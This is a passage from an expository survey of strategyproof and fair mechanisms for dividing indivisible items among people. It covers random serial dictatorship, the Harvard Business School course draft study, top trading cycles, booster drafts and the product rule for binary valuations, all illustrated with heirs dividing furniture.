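| 1 of 6 | bookcase | clock | armchair |

If Ada values the armchair at 1 and the bookcase at almost 1, her lottery is worth about 4/6 to her. Ben gets the bookcase under five of the six orders, so his lottery is worth almost 5/6 to her, or 5/4 as much as her own. She couldn't get his lottery by copying his report, because they would then compete for the bookcase and each get it only half the time.

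Averaged over all orders, Ben's item is worth at most twice as much to Ada as her own. Each order in which Ada picks before Ben can be paired with the one in which they swap places. In the first order, Ada likes her own item at least as much as Ben's. In the second, Ben chooses from the same items she chose from in the first, so she likes her item from the first order at least as much as his from the second. Ben's two items together are therefore worth at most twice as much to her as her item from the first order.

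Connor and colleagues prove that the exact limit on envy is √2, or about 1.41, when each agent wants one item. Earlier examples by Michal Feldman and others had shown that envy can come arbitrarily close to this limit. Nesterov's *Fairness and Efficiency* (2014) proves that no strategyproof and ex post efficient mechanism is envy-free.

### Several items each

Whether agents envy one another ex ante depends on how they compare lotteries. Hosseini and Larson study agents with lexicographic preferences, who compare two lotteries by their chances of getting the favourite item, and look at the second favourite only if those chances are equal. They prove that RSD is then envy-free ex ante for any quotas. In the armchair example, Ada wouldn't envy Ben if her preferences were lexicographic, because she gets the armchair half the time and he never does. More generally, if Ben gets Ada's favourite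 item under some order, he must pick before her, and she would get it if they traded places. Her chance of getting it is therefore at least as high as his. If the chances are equal, a similar comparison covers the next item on her list.

The probabilistic serial rule becomes easier to manipulate when agents receive several items. With one item each, an agent can never, by lying, get a lottery that is better for all values consistent with her ranking. Hosseini and Larson report that Kojima found in 2009 that this weaker protection fails with several items. Suppose Ada ranks four items a, b, c, d, Ben ranks them b, c, d, a, and each receives two items. If Ada is honest, she gets a for certain and has a one-half chance each of c and d. If she moves b to the top, she still gets a and has the same chance of d, but her one-half chance of c becomes a one-half chance of b. This is better for her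 under any values consistent with her ranking.

Lotteries can also make every outcome fairer than deterministic strategyproof mechanisms can. *Truthful and Almost Envy-Free Mechanism of Allocating Indivisible Goods* (Bu and Tao, 2024) uses a standard weaker than strategyproofness. A mechanism is *truthful in expectation* if an honest report maximises an agent's expected value, even if she may regret it after the draw.

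With two agents and additive values, a coin toss is enough to allocate all the items and satisfy EF1 in every outcome, which no deterministic strategyproof mechanism can guarantee with five or more items. The organiser splits the items into two bundles so that EF1 holds whichever bundle each agent gets, then tosses a coin to assign them. Each agent has a 1/2 chance of getting any given item whatever anyone reports, so nobody can raise their expected value by lying.

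There is a simple way to find the two bundles:

- List the items in Ada's order of preference and pair them off, the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on (adding a worthless item if the number is odd).
- Go through the pairs. Each time, put the item that Ben prefers into the bundle that is currently worth less to him, and the other item into the other bundle.

Each bundle gets one item from every pair. Ada likes each item in her bundle at least as much as the other bundle's item from the next pair, so EF1 holds for her. For Ben, consider the last pair in which the item he prefers went into the bundle that ends up worth more to him. That bundle wasn't ahead before this pair, so afterwards it led by at most the value of that item. Its lead never grew again, so removing the item ends his envy.

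A lottery that gives each of three agents every item with probability 1/3 can't always guarantee an EF1 outcome. In Bu and Tao's example, Ada values items a, b, c and d at 2, 1, 4 and 4, Ben values them at 1, 2, 4 and 4, and Cleo values them at 4, 4, 2 and 1. Suppose every outcome satisfied EF1. Ada must get at least one of a, c and d, since otherwise she would have at most b, while somebody else would have at least two of those three, each of which she values more than b. She gets one of them on average, so she must get exactly one every time. By the same reasoning, Ben always gets exactly one of b, c and d, and Cleo exactly one of a, b and c.

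Now suppose Cleo gets c, so that she gets neither a nor b. If she also has d, Ada has only a and envies Cleo even after one of Cleo's items is removed. If Ada has d, she can't have a, so Ben gets both a and b, and Cleo envies him in the same way. If Ben has d, Ada gets both a and b, and Cleo envies her in the same way.

Bu and Tao therefore use different probabilities for three agents. They sort the items into groups of three in order of Cleo's preferences, and she gets each item with probability 1/3. If Ada and Ben have different favourites in a group, each gets their favourite with probability 2/3, never gets the other's favourite, and gets the remaining item with probability 1/3. If they have the same favourite, all the probabilities are 1/3. Bu and Tao prove that this rule is truthful in expectation and that the organiser can arrange the lottery so that in every outcome, an agent's envy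 disappears if she adds one item to her bundle and removes one from the bundle she envies.

Another of their mechanisms guarantees each of n agents, for any n, at least 1/n of her maximin share in every outcome. With five agents and 1,000 items, the guarantee is 1/5 of the share, compared with 1/498 under the best constrained serial dictatorship.

These mechanisms can be inefficient, because the probabilities hardly depend on what people want. If Ada loves everything in one bundle and Ben loves everything in the other, the coin gives each of them the other's favourite bundle half the time. Bu and Tao find a truthful mechanism that is EF1 and Pareto efficient when an item can have only two values. With three possible values, no randomised truthful mechanism for two agents can be both Pareto efficient and envy-free up to any fixed number of items.

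### The Harvard course draft

Budish and Cantillon compared RSD with the course draft at Harvard Business School, where about 900 second-year students take ten elective courses each. Students submit a ranking of courses, and a computer uses it to pick one course for each student per round. The order of students is random in the first round and reverses in each round after that. At the end, students can exchange courses for others that still have places.

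To exploit the draft, a student needs to know only which courses will fill up. She takes her ten favourite courses and lists the popular ones first, because she can still get the others later. Budish and Cantillon prove that this strategy never leaves a student worse off than reporting truthfully would, in a model with so many students that no single report affects when a course fills up. The school made the strategy easy to follow by holding a trial run and publishing how oversubscribed each course was.

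Budish and Cantillon compared the rankings that students submitted in July 2005 with a poll from that May, in which 460 students had answered questions about their five favourite courses. Of the 47 courses that didn't fill up in the trial run, 26 were in significantly lower demand in July than in the poll, and none was in higher demand. Of the 12 courses that were oversubscribed at least twice over, seven were in higher demand and none in lower.

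To check whether the students had simply changed their minds, Budish and Cantillon surveyed 163 of them in January 2006, after the allocation was over. In their answers, demand differed significantly from the May poll for only 16 percent of courses, compared with 49 percent in July. Most of the July changes were therefore temporary, as one would expect if students were manipulating the draft. The July rankings of about 82 percent of students were also consistent with a best response to everyone else's.

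The researchers then simulated three allocations for the 456 students who had both answered the poll and submitted a July ranking, with course capacities scaled down to match. These are the results from the 2010 working paper:

| Mechanism | Students who get their favourite course | Average rank of a student's ten courses |
|---|---|---|
| Draft with honest reports | 83% | 7.76 |
| Draft with the reports students made | 60% | 8.35 |
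| RSD | 47% | 8.94 |

A student who gets her ten favourite courses has an average rank of 5.5, the best possible. Manipulation made popular courses fill up earlier, and students who postponed a course they wanted sometimes missed it. On average, 84 percent of students could have taken part in trades that benefited everyone involved. Nearly half the students were clearly worse off than if everyone had been honest, and only 5 percent were clearly better off. But RSD, which gives students no reason to lie, did even worse on both measures.

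Budish and Cantillon attribute this to what they call callousness. Under RSD, a student with a lucky draw takes all ten courses at once, even though her tenth choice may be the first choice of someone later in the order. Suppose Ada and Ben each get two of four items, which Ada ranks a, b, c, d and Ben ranks b, a, c, d. Under RSD, whoever wins the draw takes both a and b, so each gets their favourite only half the time, and the average rank of the items they receive is 2.5. If they instead take turns in a draft (ABBA or BAAB) and pick honestly, both always get their favourite, and the average rank is 2.25. The RSD allocation is Pareto efficient ex post, but ex ante the unlucky agent's loss outweighs the lucky one's gain, even if both are risk-neutral.

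The comparison depends on how students value whole schedules, which the data don't show, since students ranked only single courses. Budish and Cantillon therefore made two assumptions in turn, that students have lexicographic preferences and that they care about average rank. Under both, a large majority of students do better with the draft as they played it than with RSD. The comparison also relies on honest answers to the May poll. The school used the poll to adjust the capacity of some courses, so students may have had a small incentive to exaggerate. For courses outside a student's top five, Budish and Cantillon used the order in the July rankings, which probably makes the harm from manipulation look smaller than it was.

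A college can also improve on separate lotteries for courses and dorm rooms by linking them. *Paired Course and Dorm Allocation* (2025) studies students who need both and differ only in how much they care about one relative to the other. In this setting, a paired serial dictatorship makes some students better off ex ante, and none worse off, than running RSD separately for courses and rooms. Students never have to report their full preferences. Budish and Cantillon instead keep the draft format, and the published version of their study proposes a new draft that reduces the harm from manipulation.

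## Strategyproof mechanisms that give up one of the conditions

Drawing the picking order by lottery still produces a constrained serial dictatorship each time. An organiser who wants a different kind of mechanism has to give up neutrality, nonbossiness or strategyproofness, or assume simpler preferences than the theorems do.

### Treating items differently

Neutrality is easy to accept if the organiser has no reason to distinguish between items, but it is less natural when some items already belong to someone or the items come in different kinds. Without neutrality, the organiser can decide in advance that Ada may choose among certain items and Ben among others.

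*Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments* describes every strategyproof mechanism that divides all the items between two agents with additive values. All of them are *picking-exchange mechanisms*, which have two parts:

- **Picking.** Each agent has a group of items and a preset list of bundles from that group, called offers. She takes the offer she likes best, and the other agent gets the rest of the group.
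- **Exchange.** Each agent owns some further items. The organiser has a preset list of deals, each of which swaps some of Ada's items for some of Ben's, and carries out a deal if both agents gain from it. No item may appear in two deals.

Suppose the estate also contains a globe (g) and a hat stand (h), and the two heirs value the items as follows:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
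| Ada | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

Ada's offers are {a} and {b, c}, and Ben's are {d} and {e}. Ada owns f, Ben owns g and h, and the only deal swaps f for g and h. Ada takes {b, c}, worth 7 to her, and leaves a for Ben. Ben takes e and leaves d for Ada. The deal goes ahead because both gain from it: Ada gives up an item worth 3 to her for items worth 4, and Ben gives up items worth 4 to him for one worth 6. Ada ends with {b, c, d, g, h}, worth 16 to her, and Ben with {a, e, f}, worth 15 to him.

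Neither Ada nor Ben can gain by lying. Ada's report doesn't affect Ben's offers, and since her values are additive, what she gets from one group doesn't change what the other groups are worth to her. If she misreports how she values the swap, she can only block it when it helps her or agree to it when it hurts her.

Overlapping deals would give the agents a reason to lie. Suppose Ada could swap the footstool for either the globe or the hat stand, and either swap would benefit both heirs, but Ada would rather get the globe and Ben would rather give up the hat stand. If the organiser chose the hat stand, Ada could claim to value it less than the footstool, which would leave the globe as the only possible deal. If the organiser chose the globe, Ben could claim to value it more than the footstool, which would leave only the hat stand.

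The proof recovers these parts from a mechanism's outcomes by finding the sets each agent controls, in the sense used in the section on fairness. In the example, the largest sets Ada controls are {a, f} and {b, c, f}. The footstool is in both, so she owns it, and the rest of each set is one of her offers.

If the mechanism must also be neutral and values are strict, the only possibility is that one agent takes a preset number of items and the other gets the rest. Bundled offers, ownership and deals therefore require the organiser to treat items differently. For three or more agents, the same paper constructs a larger family of mechanisms, in which a further mechanism divides the items an agent leaves among the others and may depend on what she left. Nobody has found all the strategyproof mechanisms for more than two agents.

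### Owning and trading single items

If each agent receives only one item, the organiser doesn't need a preset list of deals. In *top trading cycles*, which Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf attributed to David Gale in 1974, each agent starts with one item and points to the owner of her favourite, who may be herself. If we follow the pointing from agent to agent, we eventually return to someone already visited, so there is always at least one cycle. Each agent in a cycle takes her favourite and leaves, and the others repeat the procedure with the remaining items.

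Pápai's *hierarchical exchange*, published in 2000, also allows one agent to start with several items and another with none. The organiser decides in advance who takes over an owner's remaining items when she leaves. Suppose Ada owns the armchair and the bookcase, Ben owns the clock, and Cleo owns nothing. Ada likes the clock best, and Ben and Cleo like the armchair best. Ada trades the armchair for Ben's clock, both leave, and Cleo takes over the bookcase. If Ada had liked the armchair best, she would have left with it, and the bookcase would have passed to the successor the organiser had named. A serial dictatorship is the special case in which one agent owns everything, a second takes over all that the first leaves, and so on.

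An agent loses nothing by pointing to her favourite first. She keeps her own items until she leaves, and anyone whose pointing leads to her can't leave before she does, so the trades open to her now will still be open later. The outcome is also Pareto efficient, by the same argument as for a serial dictatorship.

Giving up neutrality therefore does not reduce efficiency here, but the organiser has to decide who owns what. This is easy when people already hold the items, as tenants hold flats, and nobody then ends up with something she likes less than what she had. When nobody has a claim, assigning ownership by lot only gives the random serial dictatorship again, as the previous section explained.

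This kind of ownership doesn't extend to bundles if the outcome must be efficient. *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* (Root and Ahn, 2020) studies agents who may each receive up to a fixed number of items and may rank bundles in any strict order. If that number is two or more, only sequential dictatorships are both efficient and able to prevent groups from gaining by lying together.

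Root and Ahn show that with two agents, Ada and Ben, an efficient and strategyproof mechanism must let one of them win whenever their favourite bundles overlap. The winner gets their favourite bundle, and the other gets the best bundle compatible with it. Suppose Ada wins when both want only the armchair.

1. Ada must also win when she wants {a, b} and Ben wants {a}. Otherwise, if her second choice were {a}, she would gain by claiming to want only the armchair.
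2. She must also win when she wants {a, b} and Ben wants {b}. Otherwise, a Ben whose first choice was {a} and second choice {b} would gain by claiming to want only the bookcase.
3. She must also win when both want only the bookcase. Otherwise, if her second choice were {a, b}, she would gain by claiming to want both items.

So whoever wins the armchair also wins the bookcase. If each agent can have only one item, two agents' favourites conflict only when they are the same item, so this argument doesn't apply, and different agents can own different items.

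### Picking from separate pools

An organiser who accepts some inefficiency can give everyone several items with a *booster draft*. The items are divided into pools, each containing as many items as there are agents, and each agent takes one item from each pool. The picking order can differ from pool to pool. Caspari (2020), in *Booster Draft Mechanism for Multi-Object Assignment*, takes the idea from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, in which players open packs of cards, take one card each and pass the rest on.

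In this example, adapted from Caspari, the heirs pick from two pools. They pick from the armchair, bookcase and clock in the order Ada, Ben, Cleo, and from the desk, easel and footstool in the reverse order.

| Heir | Ranking, best first | From {a, b, c} | From {d, e, f} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | d, b, a, c, f, e | b | f |
| Ben | b, a, c, e, f, d | a | e |
| Cleo | b, d, e, f, a, c | c | d |

The mechanism is strategyproof and nonbossy, like the earlier rule in which professors chose undergraduate and graduate courses in opposite orders. The mechanism isn't neutral, because the organiser decides which items belong together.

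With two pools and the picking order reversed in the second, the outcome is always EF1. Of any two agents, each picks before the other in one of the pools. Suppose Ada removes from Ben's bundle the item he took from the pool where he picked before her. His remaining item comes from the pool where she picked before him, so she likes her own item from that pool at least as much. Three heirs can therefore divide six items by a strategyproof mechanism that satisfies EF1 and allocates every item, whereas a mechanism that was also neutral and nonbossy would have to discard two of them. Booster drafts thus settle the question that Chernulich and Yenmez leave open about larger groups when each agent gets exactly two items, unless the mechanism must also be neutral.

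With two heirs and four items, this is the mechanism with two groups of two from the section on fairness. If Ada picks from {a, b}, Ben picks from {c, d}, and both rank the items a, b, c, d, then Ada gets {a, d} and Ben gets {b, c}.

More pools make the guarantee weaker. With ten pools, the organiser can arrange the orders so that, for any two agents, each picks before the other in exactly five. Caspari proves that any envy then disappears once the best five items are removed from the envied bundle and the worst five from the envious agent's own. No strategyproof mechanism that is efficient under pairwise dominance can guarantee this limit on envy, so a booster draft must sometimes be inefficient in this sense. In the table, Ada prefers Cleo's desk to her own bookcase and Cleo prefers the bookcase, but they can't swap. If the organiser let them trade afterwards, they might no longer pick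 honestly.

Well-chosen pools can remove the problem. Suppose three siblings share three expensive, three medium-priced and three cheap heirlooms, and all prefer any expensive item to any medium-priced one and any medium-priced item to any cheap one. Caspari finds that if each pool consists of one price class, the outcome is EF1 and efficient under pairwise dominance. This works only if the siblings agree about the classes.

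Sometimes the pools are given, as in an economics department Caspari studied, where each graduate student teaches one course in the autumn and one in the spring. Many are international students whose visas limit them to twenty hours of work a week, so they can't take two jobs in the same semester. With one pool per semester, a booster draft is efficient under pairwise dominance. Caspari simulated it on the students' 2018 rankings, and it was more efficient and fairer than the department's actual assignment. It was also fairer than a serial dictatorship and about as efficient.

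When items come in given categories of equal size, neutrality can be weakened to hold only within each category. In *A market design solution to a multi-category housing allocation problem*, Caspari (2023) proves that in every strategyproof and nonbossy mechanism that satisfies this weaker condition, agents take turns choosing an item from each category.

### Letting one agent's report affect the others

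The usual defence of nonbossiness is that it prevents bribery and blackmail. *Nonbossy Mechanisms* (2023), which studies settings with payments, defends a version of the condition as protection against agents' secondary goals. Without it, an agent might change her report to help a friend or hurt a rival when doing so leaves her own outcome unchanged.

Thomson questions such interpretations and objects that nonbossiness is too weak in some respects and too strong in others. It doesn't prevent most bribery, for example. If Ada has a quota of one and barely prefers the armchair to the bookcase, Ben can pay her to take the bookcase and leave him the armchair. Nonbossiness allows this because her own bundle changes too. Yet it forbids even effects that the other agents would welcome.

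Without nonbossiness, the organiser can use the mechanism by Chernulich and Yenmez that the section on fairness mentioned, which is neutral, strategyproof and EF1 for three agents and five items:

1. Ada gets the item she ranks first.
2. Her next two items form one pool, and her last two form another.
3. Ben picks first from the pool she ranks higher, and Cleo gets the other item in it. Cleo picks first from the lower pool, and Ben gets the other item.

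Suppose Ada ranks the items a, c, b, d, e, Ben ranks them b, a, d, c, e, and Cleo ranks them b, d, c, e, a. Ada gets a, and the pools are {b, c} and {d, e}. Ben takes b and leaves c for Cleo, and Cleo takes d and leaves e for Ben.

The mechanism is neutral because the pools depend on Ada's ranking and not on the items' names. It is strategyproof because Ada always gets her favourite item, and neither Ben nor Cleo can affect the pools. It also satisfies EF1. Ada doesn't envy anyone once one of their two items is removed, because she has her favourite. Ben and Cleo each pick first from one pool, as in a booster draft, so neither envies the other once the item the other picked first is removed. Neither envies Ada once her only item is removed.

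But Ada now decides how Ben and Cleo share the rest. If she swaps b and d in her report, the pools become {c, d} and {b, e}. Ben then gets d and e, Cleo gets b and c, and Ada still gets a. Ada gains nothing by lying, but she also has no reason to rank her last four items accurately or to refuse a gift from Cleo for misreporting them. The outcome can also be inefficient, since Ben and Cleo may each prefer an item that the other took.

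The rule works only if at least one agent receives a single item. With ten agents, it can allocate up to nineteen items, while a neutral, strategyproof and nonbossy mechanism that satisfies EF1 can allocate at most eleven.

### When agents want items or don't

The theorems that lead to constrained serial dictatorships assume that preferences may be lexicographic, or at least vary widely. If each agent either wants an item or doesn't, and cares only about how many wanted items she gets, a much fairer mechanism is possible. Brandl, Suksompong and Teh (2026), in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations*, report that Daniel Halpern and colleagues proved this mechanism strategyproof in 2020.

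The organiser discards any item nobody wants, counts the wanted items each agent would receive under each allocation, and chooses the allocation with the largest product of these counts. If some agents must go without, the organiser first maximises the number of agents who get a wanted item. The chosen allocation also maximises the smallest count, then the second smallest, and so on.

Suppose Ada wants a, b, c and d, Ben wants a, b, c and e, and nobody wants f. Ada gets d and Ben gets e, which leaves three items that both want. Splitting these two and one gives a product of 3 × 2 = 6, while giving all three to one heir gives 4 × 1 = 4. The organiser uses a fixed order of the heirs to decide who gets two. If Ada comes first, she gets {a, b, d} and Ben gets {c, e}.

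The mechanism is efficient, neutral and EF1 as well as strategyproof. Because the organiser discards items that nobody reports wanting, an agent cannot gain by hiding her wish for some items to get more of the contested ones. Suppose both heirs want a and b, and only Ada wants d and e. If she is honest, she gets d and e, and Ben gets a and b. If she hides her wish for d and e, she gets only one of a and b, and the organiser discards d and e. If the organiser gave her d and e anyway, she would end up with three items she wants instead of two. According to Brandl and colleagues, no way of breaking ties makes the product rule strategyproof if the organiser has to hand out every item.

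EF1 and efficiency alone don't determine this mechanism. Suppose Ada wants a, b, c and d, and Ben wants c, d, e, f, g and h. The product rule gives each of them four items. If Ada got only a and b and Ben got the other six, the outcome would still be efficient, and Ada wouldn't envy Ben, because she wants only two of his items.

Brandl and colleagues prove that, for any number of agents, the product rule is the only rule that satisfies five conditions: EF1, strategyproofness, neutrality, handing out exactly the items that somebody wants, and a condition related to nonbossiness. Under the last condition, the allocation must not change if an agent stops wanting an item she didn't receive.

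The drawback is that agents can't express how much they want an item, and those who care about some items more than others may have a reason to lie. Suppose Ada values the armchair at 10 and the desk and easel at 1 each, and Ben wants only the armchair. If Ada says yes to all three, she gets the desk and the easel. If she says yes only to the armchair and the tie-breaking rule favours her, she gets the armchair.

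Another restriction suits hospital shifts or office duties, where many units are interchangeable and each person has an ideal number of each kind. Erlanson and Szwagrzak (2014), in *Strategy-proof package assignment*, replace efficiency with *unanimity*, which requires only that everyone gets her ideal bundle whenever that is possible. With two conditions on how the outcome responds to changes in the agents or the supply, this allows strategyproof mechanisms that divide each kind as equally as people's wishes permit. For example, if Ada, Ben and Cleo want 2, 5 and 6 shifts and there are only 10, they get 2, 4 and 4. Ben can't raise his share by asking for more. But with several kinds of duty, two people who have too little of different kinds may both want to trade, and the mechanism doesn't let them. Among the strategyproof mechanisms that meet these conditions, only sequential dictatorships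 are efficient.

### Accepting some manipulation

An organiser can also keep a picking sequence such as round robin and accept a weaker form of strategyproofness. Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill proposed one in 2020 that rules out only *obvious* manipulations, meaning those that improve an agent's worst possible outcome or her best possible one.

Chernulich and Yenmez prove that no picking sequence is obviously manipulable by agents with additive values. Suppose Ada picks first and fourth. Three items are gone before her second pick, so an honest report guarantees her favourite item and one at least as good as her fourth favourite. If the others rank the items as she does, no report gets her anything better. In the best case, the others want different items, and an honest report gets her two favourites. An agent who compares only worst cases and best cases therefore has no reason to lie.

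Agents who know more, like the business students at Harvard, can still gain by lying. Drawing the order only after everyone has reported doesn't remove the incentive either. In an example from Chernulich and Yenmez, Ada ranks five items a, b, c, d, e, and Ben ranks them a, c, d, b, e. They alternate for four turns, and whoever picked second also takes the last item. Suppose Ada reports c above b and Ben reports truthfully. If Ada picks first, she gets a and b, as she would have by telling the truth. If she picks second, she gets b, c and e instead of b, d and e.

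| Who picks first | Ada is honest | Ada lies |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | {a, b} | {a, b} |
| Ben | {b, d, e} | {b, c, e} |

The lie never hurts her and sometimes gets her c instead of d, so she gains whatever the chances of the draw.

An organiser might instead accept that agents will be strategic and judge a mechanism by the allocations that result. Round robin does well by this standard, since its pure Nash equilibria are EF1 (see the section on fairness). If two agents pick in person and know each other's rankings, each can anticipate the other's later picks. David Kohler and R. Chandrasekaran showed in 1971 how to find the resulting allocation by working backwards from the last turn. At each step, the agent whose turn it is gets the item the other agent likes least among those not yet assigned.

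In the earlier example where Ada and Ben alternate, Ada ranks the items a, b, c, d, and Ben ranks them b, c, d, a. Working backwards from the last pick, we find that Ada takes b, Ben takes c, Ada takes a, and Ben takes d. Ada gets her two favourites, just as she did when she manipulated the mechanism. Ben gets {c, d}, and his envy disappears if we remove b from Ada's bundle. Whether strategic play always preserves EF1 in this picking game is an open question, according to Chernulich and Yenmez. The prediction also requires the heirs to know each other's rankings, which strategyproof mechanisms don't.

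Eric Budish's *approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes* relies on the fact that, with enough participants, an individual's report hardly affects anyone else's options. Each student gets a nearly equal budget of artificial money, a computer looks for course prices at which demand roughly matches the number of places, and each student receives her favourite affordable schedule. Envy never exceeds the value of a single course, and reporting honestly is approximately optimal when there are many students. The Wharton School has used this mechanism to allocate courses. But students must report how much they value each course, and Chernulich and Yenmez point out that the approximation error doesn't shrink as the group gets smaller, so with three heirs and six items, two heirs could be promised the same armchair.
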